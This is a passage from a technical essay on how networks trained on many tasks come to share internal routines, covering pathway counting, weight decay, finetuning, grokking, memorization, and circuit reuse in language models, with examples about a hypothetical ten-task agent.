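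Their main example has M input domains and M output domains. Each input domain has its own first layer of weights, and each output domain has its own last layer, with a hidden layer between them. In each task, the network receives an item from one input domain and produces its description in one output domain, so there are M² possible tasks, or routes. The gates open the relevant input and output and close the others.

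The gradient for any layer is a sum over the routes that pass through it, which Saxe and colleagues call pathway counting. With ten input and ten output domains, all 100 routes pass through the hidden layer but only ten pass through each input layer, so the hidden layer learns faster, other things equal. By the end of a long training run, its weights for a given pattern have grown √M times as much as those in the outer layers.

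The network does not have to share its hidden layer in this way. It could give each route a private hidden path, or have small groups of routes share one. Let P be the number of routes that share a hidden path, from 1 for a private path to M² for a fully shared one. When training includes every route, the equations are

τ dB₁/dt = (√P / M²) B₂B₁ (S − B₂B₁²D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P / M²) B₁² (S − B₂B₁²D)

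Here B₁ is the strength of one pattern in the input and output layers, and B₂ is its strength in the hidden layer. S is the strength of the correlation between inputs and outputs for that pattern, D is how much the inputs vary along it, and τ sets the time scale. The bracketed term is the remaining error, like s − ab in the two-weight network. The outer layers have a factor of √P because a path serving P routes connects √P input domains to √P output domains, so each outer layer takes part in √P of the routes.

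Raising P makes every layer learn faster. From equal and very small starting weights, these equations imply that a private path takes about 2.5 times as long to take off as a path with four routes, and about 24 times as long as a path with 100 routes. When one network contains several kinds of paths, they all reduce the same error. In this pathway race, the most widely shared path grows first and leaves little error for the others to reduce.

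Saxe and colleagues tested this in a network with seven input and seven output domains. Its hidden layer was always open and large enough to store different routes separately. Starting from small random weights, the network still followed the curve for full sharing. After training, the same item produced similar activity in the first hidden layer whichever input domain it came from, even for domains that had never been trained with a common output.

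A shared hidden layer lets the network handle pairings of input and output domains that it never trained on. The input weights translate each input domain into a common code, and the output weights translate that code into each output domain. In simulations with ten input and ten output domains, the network transferred reliably to untrained pairings once training included about 40% of the output domains for each input domain. With fewer, sharing speeds up learning less, and the network made large errors on untrained pairings.

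The same threshold appeared with real images. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Saxe and colleagues shuffled the pixels in 100 fixed ways and the labels in 100 ways, then paired them to make 10,000 tasks. For CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, they paired 40 rotations with 40 shufflings of the labels to make 1,600 tasks. In both cases the network did about as well on untrained tasks as on trained ones once it had been trained on roughly 40% of all the tasks. A variant with a nonlinear function between its layers needed only about 25%, so the threshold depends on the network.

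These results are strong evidence for sharing when tasks have a common core, but the setup made learning much easier. The researchers set the gates by hand, so the network didn't have to learn which parts each task needed. Every route also had the same underlying mapping. Without the shuffling, all 10,000 MNIST tasks are the same problem of recognizing ten digits. By contrast, finding a bug and exporting a picture may share a first step, but most of the later steps differ. In the CIFAR test, a separate network already trained on CIFAR-10 first converted the photographs into useful features.

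The untrained tasks were also new combinations of familiar parts, since every input and output domain had appeared in training. This is more like an agent handling a familiar kind of request in a familiar program for the first time than like an agent facing an unfamiliar program.

Networks can sometimes learn their gates instead of having them set by hand. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024), gradient descent trained gates and weights together while two tasks alternated. When the gates learned quickly and had limits on their size, the network adapted faster with each switch because it could select weights already specialized for the task. It also quickly learned new tasks that combined the old ones. A comparison model without these gates reached a low loss in the early blocks of training but did not get faster at switching. Even in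 this small case, learning the gates took special conditions.

### Starting weights and step size

The shared path's advantage also depends on small starting weights. In the two-path example with ten tasks, starting every weight at 0.5 instead of 0.01 raises the private path's final share of the output from 0.025% to about 28%. The shared weight then has to grow by a factor of only 1.7, so its higher growth rate has little time to compound.

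Researchers distinguish two regimes of training. In the rich regime, training substantially changes the features a network computes. In the lazy regime, the features stay close to their random start, and the network fits its tasks by slightly adjusting how it combines them. Large starting weights lead to lazy training in wide networks because their random features are already varied enough to fit the data.

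When Saxe and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights in the routing task, every network reached zero error on the routes it trained on, but only those with small starting weights transferred to the rest. Networks with large starting weights gave each input domain its own random-looking internal code, so output weights trained on one domain did not work for another. The image tests gave the same result. A perfect training score is therefore not evidence that a network has built a shared subroutine.

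Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model that already has useful features and whose weights are no longer small or random. The race therefore describes the first stage of training better than the later ones. Earlier training may have already determined which routes are strong by the time the agent practices its ten tasks.

An early advantage can matter a lot. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) examined networks with two competing pathways. When the experimenters handicapped one pathway during training, the other learned the features instead. Nonlinear networks behaved similarly.

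However, an early lead may not last if the network keeps training on the tasks together. Suppose the network in the two-path example first trains on one task alone, so that its shared and private paths each supply half the output. If it then trains on both tasks, the shared path grows to fit the second and makes the first task's output too large. Correcting this error shrinks the first task's private path to about 1%, the same result as training on both tasks from the start.

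The analysis so far assumes very small steps. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that large steps can partly undo the outcome of a race. The argument depends on sharpness, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes around a solution. If a solution is too sharp for the step size, gradient descent keeps overshooting it and cannot settle there.

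Kim and Lee study several pathways of equal depth that all receive the same data. They prove that when the pathways have more than two layers, a solution that uses only one of them is sharper than one that divides the work evenly. In simulations with large steps, one pathway first got ahead of the others, as the small-step theory predicts. Its output then swung above and below the target, which gradually shifted part of the work to the other pathways. The same happened in a small nonlinear network.

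Those pathways all serve the same number of tasks. When one path serves more tasks than the others, the same argument implies that large steps can weaken gradient descent's preference for it. In the two-path example with ten tasks, the solution that uses only the shared path has a sharpness of 4, while the one that uses only private paths has a sharpness of 0.4. Gradient descent can settle at the shared solution only if its step size is below 0.5. At a step size of 0.6, the shared path still dominates at first, but overshooting then strengthens the private paths until they supply about 18% of the output. An eleventh task would then start with 82% of the right answer instead of nearly all of it, so the preference for sharing is weaker in this example but still present.

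### Networks that set their own gates

Many ordinary networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit is therefore a linear unit with a gate that the unit's own input controls. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to find, for a given ReLU network, a gated linear network that produces the same outputs throughout training. The linear network's gates show which parts of the ReLU network work together.

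The first experiment trained a ReLU network on a problem that could be solved with either a straight or a bent boundary between the classes. Changing the distance between the classes changed which solution was faster to learn, and the network's loss followed the faster one each time. The network switched to the bent boundary while a straight one would still have worked, so the speed of learning, rather than simplicity, determined which solution it learned.

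The main experiment is closer to training on many tasks. The network received an item and one of three contexts, and had to list the item's properties. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. The natural design for the network would have a common part for the general properties and a separate part for each context.

The network learned the common part, which was active on every example and captured the average answer. The remaining units formed three groups, each active in two of the three contexts, and no units were specific to a single context. Each group also produced properties that were wrong for the current context, and the other active groups canceled them. With four or five contexts, each group was active in all but one, so reuse increased with the number of contexts.

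Jarvis and colleagues argue that networks develop this arrangement because it learns fastest. They prove that removing inputs or outputs from a pathway can only slow it down, which rules out most alternatives, and then simulate the two that remain. The design with a separate part for each context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network's loss.

With a second hidden layer, the network shared its first layer completely across contexts. The common pathway appeared after about 500 passes through the data, and the context pathways after about 12,000. The exact timing now varied between runs, and the networks did not always find the best features.

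This supports the idea that networks learn shared structure first, but it complicates the division between shared and task-specific subroutines. The ten-task agent might store the menu fact in units that the other nine tasks also use. If the rest of the network canceled the fact's effects on those nine, the fact would affect only one task. The method explains a network only if a few pathways describe it well, and Jarvis and colleagues applied it to small networks on tasks they had designed.

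Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, give a related result for deeper ReLU networks with small starting weights. They show that the best direction for leaving the initial plateau has one dominant pattern in its deeper layers. The guaranteed size of that pattern's lead over all the others increases with the layer's depth. This is a reason to expect deep networks to learn something simple first, but it does not show whether that first pattern is useful on many tasks.

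### Transformers and the choice of optimizer

Zhang and colleagues describe transformers, the networks behind most language models, in the same framework as other networks. In their account, a network adds one effective unit at a time. The unit may be a hidden neuron, an image filter or, in a transformer, an attention head, which moves information from some positions in a text to others. Between additions, the network stays near a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but not at a minimum.

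The cause of the steps differs between architectures. Linear networks learn the stronger patterns in the data first. In the simplified attention that Zhang and colleagues analyze, the heads that happen to start with larger weights grow first. This kind of network still learns a solution with one head before a solution with two, but which head it uses first can depend on chance.

According to *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), simplified attention heads that start almost identical all move toward the same leading pattern at first. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained a three-layer transformer to predict the next token from pairs of tokens earlier in the same text. Three different circuits could make this prediction, and the starting weights determined which one the model learned. All three worked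 on the same examples, so none had the advantage of being useful on more tasks.

The choice of optimizer can reverse the result. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) repeated the routing experiment with seven input and seven output domains, training each input with only two of the outputs. This covered 29% of the routes, below the earlier threshold. Plain gradient descent with small random batches learned the common mapping and transferred it to all the untrained routes. A simplified version of Muon fitted the training routes just as well but memorized each of them separately and failed on the untrained ones.

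They explain the failure using P, the number of routes that share a path. Because the simplified Muon evens out the patterns in each update, the factors of P and √P drop out of the equations, and the shared path loses its head start. Other conditions, such as the random starting weights, then determine which path dominates.

Plain gradient descent favors the stronger pattern, which is not always the one that generalizes. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, and the pixel's position gave away the label. When the pixel was dim, plain gradient descent relied mostly on the digit's shape, and its best accuracy on digits without the pixel was higher than Muon's. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger pattern, plain gradient descent relied on it instead and did worse than Muon. Networks learn a shared routine first because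 many tasks make it strong, and a misleading cue that is present in every task has the same advantage.

Their transformer experiment used the numbers 1 to 8 in a circle. Each sequence moved around the circle by a fixed amount, such as two places forward or three places back. The model trained on moves of 1, 2 and 3 forward and 1 and 3 back, and was then tested on moving 2 back. With plain gradient descent, the two-layer model moved 2 back nearly as well as 2 forward, relying mainly on one attention head. With Muon, it spread the work more evenly over its heads and did poorly on the new move. The model trained with Adam also seemed to miss the shared rule.

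This success was fragile. Plain gradient descent also failed on the new move when Dragutinović and colleagues changed the loss to cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. It failed too when they added layer normalization, and when they added the blocks of ordinary neurons that transformers usually have between attention layers. Most large language models have all three features and are not trained with plain gradient descent. The theory therefore explains well why networks can build shared routines, but it gives weak grounds for predicting that a particular language model will.

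Another test suggests that the order of learning was at least part of the problem. Dragutinović and colleagues trained the transformer with a version of Adam that updated only one head at first and gradually added the rest. The transformer did better on the unseen move than when the same optimizer updated every head from the start, although its success varied greatly with the learning rate. Presenting the moves in a gradual order did not help Muon.

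## Why a shared solution may or may not last

A shared routine can win the pathway race and still disappear later. The race ends when the errors become small, but developers often train well beyond that point and may change the mixture of tasks along the way. The network can then replace the routine with a solution that fits the data better or needs smaller weights. Whether the routine survives depends more on how it compares with other solutions on fit and weight size than on how early the network learned it.

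### What weight decay charges for a copy

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A weight then keeps its size only if the tasks' gradients keep offsetting the decay.

Suppose K tasks have separate outputs, and all of them need the same feature at strength 1. The feature has one input weight w and an output weight v for each task that uses it, and its strength on a task is wv. If all K tasks use one copy, each output weight must be 1/w, so the sum of squares is

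w² + K/w²

The smallest possible value is 2√K, when w² = √K. A separate copy for each task adds 2, or 2K altogether. For ten tasks, the total is 6.3 with one shared copy and 20 with ten separate copies. An eleventh task adds only 0.31 if it uses the shared copy, but 2 if it has its own.

Weight decay can even replace private routines that already work. In the two-path example from the previous section, weight decay of strength λ changes the equations to

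du/dt = 2ue − λu

dv/dt = 2ve/K − λv

Suppose the private paths already solve all K tasks and the shared path is close to zero. Each private weight gets only 1/K of the gradient, so weight decay shrinks it until the error e reaches Kλ/2. That error makes the shared weight grow at a rate of (K − 1)λ. Eventually the shared path solves the tasks instead, and the private weights decay toward zero. Without weight decay, no error would remain and the private paths would stay as they were.

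*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) shows more generally that weight decay encourages the outputs of a ReLU network to share units. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) examines the two-layer network that fits several tasks with the smallest sum of squared weights. When the input is a single number, this network almost always joins neighboring data points with straight lines. For N points it needs only N − 1 units, all of which contribute to every output, even if the tasks are unrelated. Finding a unit that contributes to many tasks is therefore weak evidence of a common skill like looking around.

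*How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte, 2021) shows that the benefit of training on several tasks can vanish without this kind of coupling. Under the paper's definition, a method gains nothing from multi-task training if deleting the other tasks' data never changes its solution to the remaining task. Several well-known theories of infinitely wide networks describe such a method. In these theories, the hidden features stay fixed, as in lazy training, and the penalty is a sum of squares that separates by task.

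When weight decay applies to all the layers and the features can change, the penalty depends on the combined length √(a₁² + a₂² + …) of a feature's effects on all the tasks, so it can't be split into a separate penalty for each task. Raising one effect from 0 to 1 adds 1 to this length if the others are zero, but only about 0.0035 if two others are already 100.

Heiss and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a task whose four data points all lie on one line, so many functions fit them. On its own, this task leads to the solution (x₁ + 2x₂)/5. When it is combined with a second task whose answer is x₂, the first task's solution becomes x₂/2, because the second task's data lowers the penalty for using x₂. These results describe the weights that minimize the penalized loss, which gradient descent may not find.

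### Joint training and finetuning

Developers usually pretrain a network on a broad collection of data and then finetune it, meaning that they continue training on a narrower set of tasks. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, compare this with joint training, using one auxiliary task and one main task. Let a be a feature's strength on the auxiliary task and m its strength on the main task. The penalty for joint training, summed over features, is

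2 Σ √(a² + m²)

If the auxiliary task does not use a feature, using it for the main task adds a penalty of 2|m|, which favors solutions with few new features. If a is much larger than m, the added penalty is only about m²/a, so the main task can use many existing features with little added penalty.

For finetuning, Lippl and Lindsey reset the output weights to a constant γ after pretraining and then trained on the main task alone. In a simplified linear network that starts pretraining from tiny weights, gradient descent picks the solution with the smallest value of

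Σ c q(2m/c), with c = |a| + γ² and q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

In this model, finetuning favors reuse much more strongly than joint training does. If the main task needs a feature at strength 1 and γ² is 0.0001, the finetuning penalty is 0.93 for a feature that pretraining left at strength 1 and 17.8 for an unused feature, or 19 times as much. In joint training, the ratio is only 2.4.

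The penalties also impose an exact trade-off between reusing features and using few of them. If raising m by 1% raises the penalty by s%, then raising a by 1% changes it by (1 − s)%. When s is near 1, the network learns a few features and largely ignores the pretrained ones, as in the rich regime. When s is near 2, it reuses pretrained features freely but doesn't tend to select a few, as in the lazy regime. Between these values, the network relies on a small subset of its pretrained features, which Lippl and Lindsey call the nested feature selection regime. This regime is much narrower in joint training.

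They found signs of it in larger networks too. They pretrained an image network on 98 categories of photographs and finetuned it to tell two other categories apart. Shrinking all its weights before finetuning improved its accuracy, and its features after finetuning then came mostly from a small part of the pretrained features. A vision transformer showed the same pattern without any shrinking.

If new tasks require looking around, finetuning would probably build on the existing routine. But the penalty applies only to the solution to the new tasks, so it doesn't guarantee that solutions to the old tasks will still work.

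Sharing is harder when tasks need features that are similar but not the same. In ReLU networks where the two tasks' features had a cosine of 0.9, finetuning beat training on the main task alone because it could adjust the features learned on the earlier task. Joint training had to keep both versions, which it stored in separate units, so it helped only when main-task data was scarce. If one task requires a thorough look around and another a quick glance, joint training might produce two routines, while finetuning might turn one into the other.

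Separate solutions can also fit within the same layers. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), a network learned several arithmetic tasks using shared inner layers and nearly orthogonal output layers. Its different solutions occupied only four to eight directions in weight space.

Collins and colleagues address how sharing begins by proving that ReLU networks recover features common to many tasks. The update to the shared layer makes the network's representations of two inputs more similar if the inputs are likely to have the same answer on a random task. It nearly eliminates the layer's sensitivity to irrelevant directions in the input and preserves its sensitivity to the relevant features on a smaller scale. The number of examples needed for a new task that uses these features then does not depend on the total number of inputs.

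The proof requires strong assumptions. The inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve, and the learning rate, weight decay and starting weights must take suitable values. With r relevant features and d inputs, the proof needs on the order of 4^r × r × d tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 19,000 for three features and 100 inputs. It also covers only a single update of the shared layer, so it does not show that the features would survive a long training run.

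### Grokking and the cheaper circuit

Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones, sometimes for a very long time, before its accuracy on them rises sharply. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms. Their main example is a small transformer learning addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock.

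A circuit that memorizes the training answers forms more quickly than a general circuit that computes the sums. But the general circuit is what Varma and colleagues call more efficient, meaning it needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Under weight decay, gradient descent can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

Memorizing requires larger weights with each new training example, but the general circuit does not. Varma and colleagues predicted a critical dataset size below which memorizing would require smaller weights than the general circuit. They took networks that had already learned to add and trained them further on a small subset of the same sums. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking. As they had also predicted, the strength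 of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. In a separate experiment near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with partial generalization.

In the ungrokking experiment, removing training examples was enough to displace the general circuit, because memorizing the remaining examples became more efficient. Similarly, an agent might lose a shared habit if later training repeated only a small part of its original tasks, even if no new task conflicted with the habit.

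Later work supports a role for weight decay but shows that the explanation is incomplete. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% with weight decay set to 0.1, and none with it set to 1.0. Varma and colleagues had noted that grokking can happen without weight decay, and suggested that gradient descent might also favor the general circuit. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) produced grokking without weight decay by training a network on the outputs of another that had already generalized. The weights grew throughout, so grokking does not require their overall size to fall.

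The general circuit may not last even when the data stays the same. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) continued two standard grokking experiments for much longer than usual. Both networks learned to generalize and then lost the ability, while still fitting the training data perfectly. Circuit efficiency does not predict this collapse. In the network that classified handwritten digits, the collapse happened over about ten million steps without weight decay, and it was smaller with weight decay.

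Some versions of Adam add the weight decay term to the gradient before rescaling the sum. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) explains that a unit whose gradient is small compared with its decay then still takes a full-sized step, which mostly shrinks its weights. This could remove features that only rare tasks use. AdamW, a common variant, applies the decay separately, without rescaling it.

### When long training favors exceptions

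In grokking, both circuits fit the training data, so training can favor the more efficient one. When memorizing gives a lower training loss, a model can instead learn the general solution first and memorize later. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied this with transformers that saw colored balls drawn from an urn and predicted the next one. Each training task was an urn with its own fixed mix of colors. The general solution estimates the mix from the draws so far, which works for any urn. The memorizing solution works out which training urn the draws probably came from and uses the mix stored for that urn, which is more accurate on the training urns but fails on new ones.

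With an intermediate number of urns, the transformers first behaved like the general solution and later like the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues model the log odds in favor of memorizing as

γ N^(1 − α) ΔL − C

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing solution's training loss is, C is a penalty for its extra complexity, and γ and α are constants. C dominates early in training, but the term containing N keeps growing. More urns raise C, so the time until the network switches to memorizing increases faster than the number of urns. Wider networks, which have more spare capacity, memorized more and relied less on the general solution. In the model, this is because their complexity penalty is smaller.

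Researchers disagree about whether training on enough tasks can make the general solution permanent. In Wurgaft and colleagues' model, the switch to the memorizing solution might take effectively forever if the two solutions gave nearly the same answers. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports a number of tasks above which transformers never left the general solution, but does not establish why. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the general solution as an early, underfitted approximation to the memorizing one, which would mean that networks generalize for a while because they have not finished fitting their training tasks.

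Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on symbol sequences from K random processes in which each symbol depended only on the one before it. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, they propose two thresholds for K. Below the lower threshold, the network memorized the processes without learning the best general solution. Between the thresholds, it learned that solution and later lost it. The solution lasted longer as K approached the upper threshold, roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the distance from it. Above the upper threshold, the network could not reliably store the individual processes, and Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that the general solution then lasts indefinitely.

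### Overwritten, gated or kept

Later training is most likely to overwrite a shared heuristic if it changes the same weights without using the heuristic. Singh and colleagues took a network that had learned arithmetic modulo one prime number and trained it on the same operation modulo another. The network learned the new task quickly but lost the old one almost at once. It kept both tasks when it also learned from the outputs of networks that had already generalized. Including the old tasks in later training should protect a heuristic similarly, provided those tasks still produce a gradient for it.

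Reinforcement learning may not always supply that gradient. If the agent looks around in every attempt, GRPO does not directly reinforce that choice, so weight decay could slowly weaken it. Once some attempts omitted the habit and failed more often, the gradient would strengthen it again. The gradient would not restore the useless habit of copying every file in this way, so weight decay could gradually remove it.

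Gating, where an agent uses a heuristic only in some contexts, is more likely when the input reveals which task the agent faces and the heuristic helps on only some tasks. In the memorizing circuit that Gibson and colleagues describe, a transformer's early layers combine information from the whole sequence to identify the process that produced it, and the result changes what later layers do. In the same way, an agent could keep its routine of looking around but learn to skip it when the instructions set a tight time limit. Spare capacity and long training both make such exceptions easier to learn.

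A heuristic is most likely to last when training continues to include many tasks that need it and the network cannot easily store a separate answer for each. For example, an agent is likely to keep looking around if the folders and programs keep changing, because it cannot memorize in advance what it will find. But if developers reuse the same hundred practice folders thousands of times, the agent could memorize their contents and stop looking.

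## What networks trained on many tasks share inside

The theory so far predicts that networks will often use shared parts for what their tasks have in common, at least under favorable conditions. Researchers have tested this by examining which parts of a trained network each task uses. Their answers depend heavily on how they define sharing.

The ten-task agent's tasks might share low-level features, such as the ability to read a file name on the screen. They might also share a procedure, such as listing a folder's contents, picking out the relevant file and opening it. Or they might share a disposition to act, such as a tendency to look around even when a task gives the agent no reason to. Tasks can share features without sharing procedures, and a shared procedure may run only when a task calls for it. The argument about gathering resources depends on a shared disposition, which is hard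 to find by examining a network's parts.

### What related tasks gain from each other

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, compared small networks that learned one task with networks that learned several at once through the same hidden layer. In one experiment, the network used a single line of 32 pixels from a simulated road to predict the steering direction. Training on the same images with eight additional tasks, such as locating the road's edges, reduced the steering error by 16% compared with the best single-task network.

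Extra tasks could help for reasons unrelated to their content, such as adding noise that prevents overfitting. To test this, Caruana shuffled the extra tasks' answers among the training examples, which broke their connection to the inputs but changed nothing else about them. The benefit disappeared, so it must have come from the information in the related tasks.

Caruana also examined the hidden units of a network trained on 120 artificial tasks. Each task used three of six variables. If the first was above ½, the answer was the second; otherwise, it was the third. Although the network received no information about which tasks were related, pairs of tasks with more variables in common relied more on the same hidden units, and pairs with none in common tended slightly to rely on different ones.

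This overlap probably comes from shared low-level features, since related tasks need to decode the same variables from the input. All 120 tasks also follow the same if-then procedure, so if the network had used one routine for it, even tasks with no variables in common should have overlapped. But a network with a single hidden layer has little room for such a routine.

An earlier paper, Caruana's *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, traces the benefits to the summing of task gradients at the hidden layer, and shows that this summing can also lead tasks to different solutions. Caruana set up two tasks that shared one good solution and each had a private alternative. When neither task favored either of its solutions, joint training usually led both to the shared one, even though the networks had enough capacity to keep the tasks separate. When the first task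 strongly favored its private solution, the second usually ended up with its own private solution too, even though it favored neither when trained alone. The first task's gradient had moved the hidden layer away from the shared solution.

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how many examples related tasks can save. Suppose n tasks all use the same k features, the network computes these features with W weights, and each task has its own small output layer. For a given accuracy, the number of examples that each task needs is at most proportional to

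k + W/n

Every task needs enough examples to learn how to use the features, but the tasks split the examples needed to learn the features themselves. With 50 features and 10,000 weights, the sum is 10,050 for one task, 1,050 for ten tasks and 60 for a thousand, and it never falls below 50. If there are no features to learn, W is zero and additional tasks don't reduce the number of examples each task needs.

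Once the network has good features, a new task needs only about k examples. Baxter's theorem guarantees this only if the network has trained on a number of tasks proportional to W and the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. The guarantee covers only average performance, so the network may still do badly on some new tasks. The theorem also assumes that the network uses one set of features for every task, so it shows the benefit of sharing features but not whether a network would share them if it didn't have to.

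### Reused motifs in recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself, so it can hold information over time. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained such networks on 15 tasks involving directions on a circle. In one task, the network had to remember a direction during a delay and then respond in that direction. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction. A separate input indicated the current task.

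To find out how the networks remembered, Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. In a network trained on these two tasks, the fixed points that held the memory formed a ring, with a place for each direction. They then gradually changed the task input from one task to the other and followed the ring. It moved smoothly and stayed intact, which suggests that both tasks used the same ring. The researchers call this kind of reusable pattern a dynamical motif.

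In networks trained on all 15 tasks, other motifs were used in groups of tasks that share a step, such as sorting directions into two categories. Switching off one cluster of units impaired performance only on tasks that required a delayed response. These motifs are shared procedures, because each carries out a step of the task and works for any direction.

Not every motif was shared. A task with a delayed, opposite response and a task with an immediate response in the same direction appeared to have no motif in common. A few tasks had motifs of their own, and these were similar across networks with different sizes and settings. The researchers also chose tasks that combine a small set of steps, which made this a favorable test for finding shared motifs.

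Small networks shared motifs, and so did networks nearly ten times as large, which suggests that the sharing isn't only due to a lack of room for separate motifs. But most of the networks were trained with a penalty on large weights, which can by itself favor a shared copy.

### Circuits in language models

Language models are much larger and learn from text that isn't divided into neat steps. Researchers study them by looking for circuits, small sets of components that together account for a particular behavior. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two circuits in GPT2-Medium. In the first task, a text mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model has to supply the other. In the second, the text lists three objects with their colors and asks for the color of one.

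Merullo and colleagues identified the important attention heads by replacing each head's activity with its activity on a different text and measuring the effect on the answer. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same for both tasks. In both, some heads detect a repeated word, others pass on a signal about it, and a final group copies a word into the answer. The main difference is that the signal marks the name to ignore in the first task and the object to look for in the second. Not all tasks overlap this way, since a circuit for a third task, which requires a number greater than a given one, had almost nothing in common with the circuit for names.

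A repair experiment provides better evidence than this count. GPT2-Medium chose the right color only 49.6% of the time. The heads that mark names to ignore were also active on the color task, but they spread their signal over all the colors instead of marking only the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that the circuit worked as it does for names. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This would be unlikely if the two tasks used the same heads for unrelated purposes, so the model seems to use part of the same procedure for both.

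Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) show why counting shared components can mislead. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, switching off another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as switching off that task's own circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another.

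In Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were blocks of neurons. These blocks may do work that any text requires, such as putting words into a useful internal form, so two tasks can share many components without following the same procedure. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises a similar problem for tasks that both end in a yes-or-no answer, because the parts they share may handle only the answer.

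Li and Subramani found nearly the opposite when they used circuits made of individual neurons. Switching off a task's own circuit now lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than switching off another task's circuit, and the circuits for unrelated tasks shared almost no neurons. But the important neurons also varied between examples of the same task, so each task doesn't have its own fixed set of neurons, either. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the others.

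An overlap of 25 heads out of 32 therefore doesn't measure how much of the procedure the two tasks share. The repair experiment is unaffected because it doesn't rely on counting heads.

### Concepts shared between languages

Translated questions provide a cleaner test because they require the same reasoning in different words. Anthropic examined what happens inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it names the opposite of "small" in several languages. In this kind of work, a feature is a pattern of activity that stands for a concept. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language. They triggered a concept of largeness, which other parts of the model then translated into the language of the question.

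Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English text made the model produce a synonym in French and Chinese as well. The languages therefore share both concepts and an operation on them, though that operation is only a single step.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They found highly similar features across languages, along with language-specific parts for producing the output. *The Same but Different*, a study of grammar in English and Chinese, also reports evidence that models use the same circuit for both languages.

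Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. If models shared features only to save space, the larger one should have shared less. In Wurgaft and colleagues' urn experiments, by contrast, wider networks memorized more. The larger language model may share more because translations have a lot in common and larger models are better at finding it. But two models are weak evidence for a trend, since they may differ in more than size.

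### One component with several jobs

A component that serves many tasks can do different things in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave five models short texts that said whether certain links existed between three points, A, B and C. For the same facts, one instruction asked whether a path led from A through B to C, and another asked whether A had a direct link to C.

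Mohapatra and Bassett slightly changed the output of one attention head and measured how later parts of the model responded. The response depended on the instruction. In the smallest model, when the instruction changed, the effect of an early head on one later head more than doubled, and its effect on another went from negative to slightly positive.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the instruction the same and edited the activity in an early layer of two of the models. They added the average difference between the model's activity when it had to report one fact and when it had to report another. The same heads in later layers then responded to the other fact, and the models answered as if the instruction had changed. In these models, what a shared head does depends partly on an internal signal about the current task.

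Factual knowledge seems to be shared even less. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) located the neurons and attention heads that models use for a particular fact in a particular task. When two tasks involved the same fact, the overlap was only 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for heads, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

The experiments suggest that the model does not simply store each fact once and read it in a different way for each task. If it did, disabling one task's way of reading facts would impair the model's use of every fact on that task, and disabling a stored fact would impair its use of that fact on every task. The experiments found neither pattern. If the same holds for the ten-task agent, a fact about the drawing program that it learned while exporting a picture might not be available when another task needs it.

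### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

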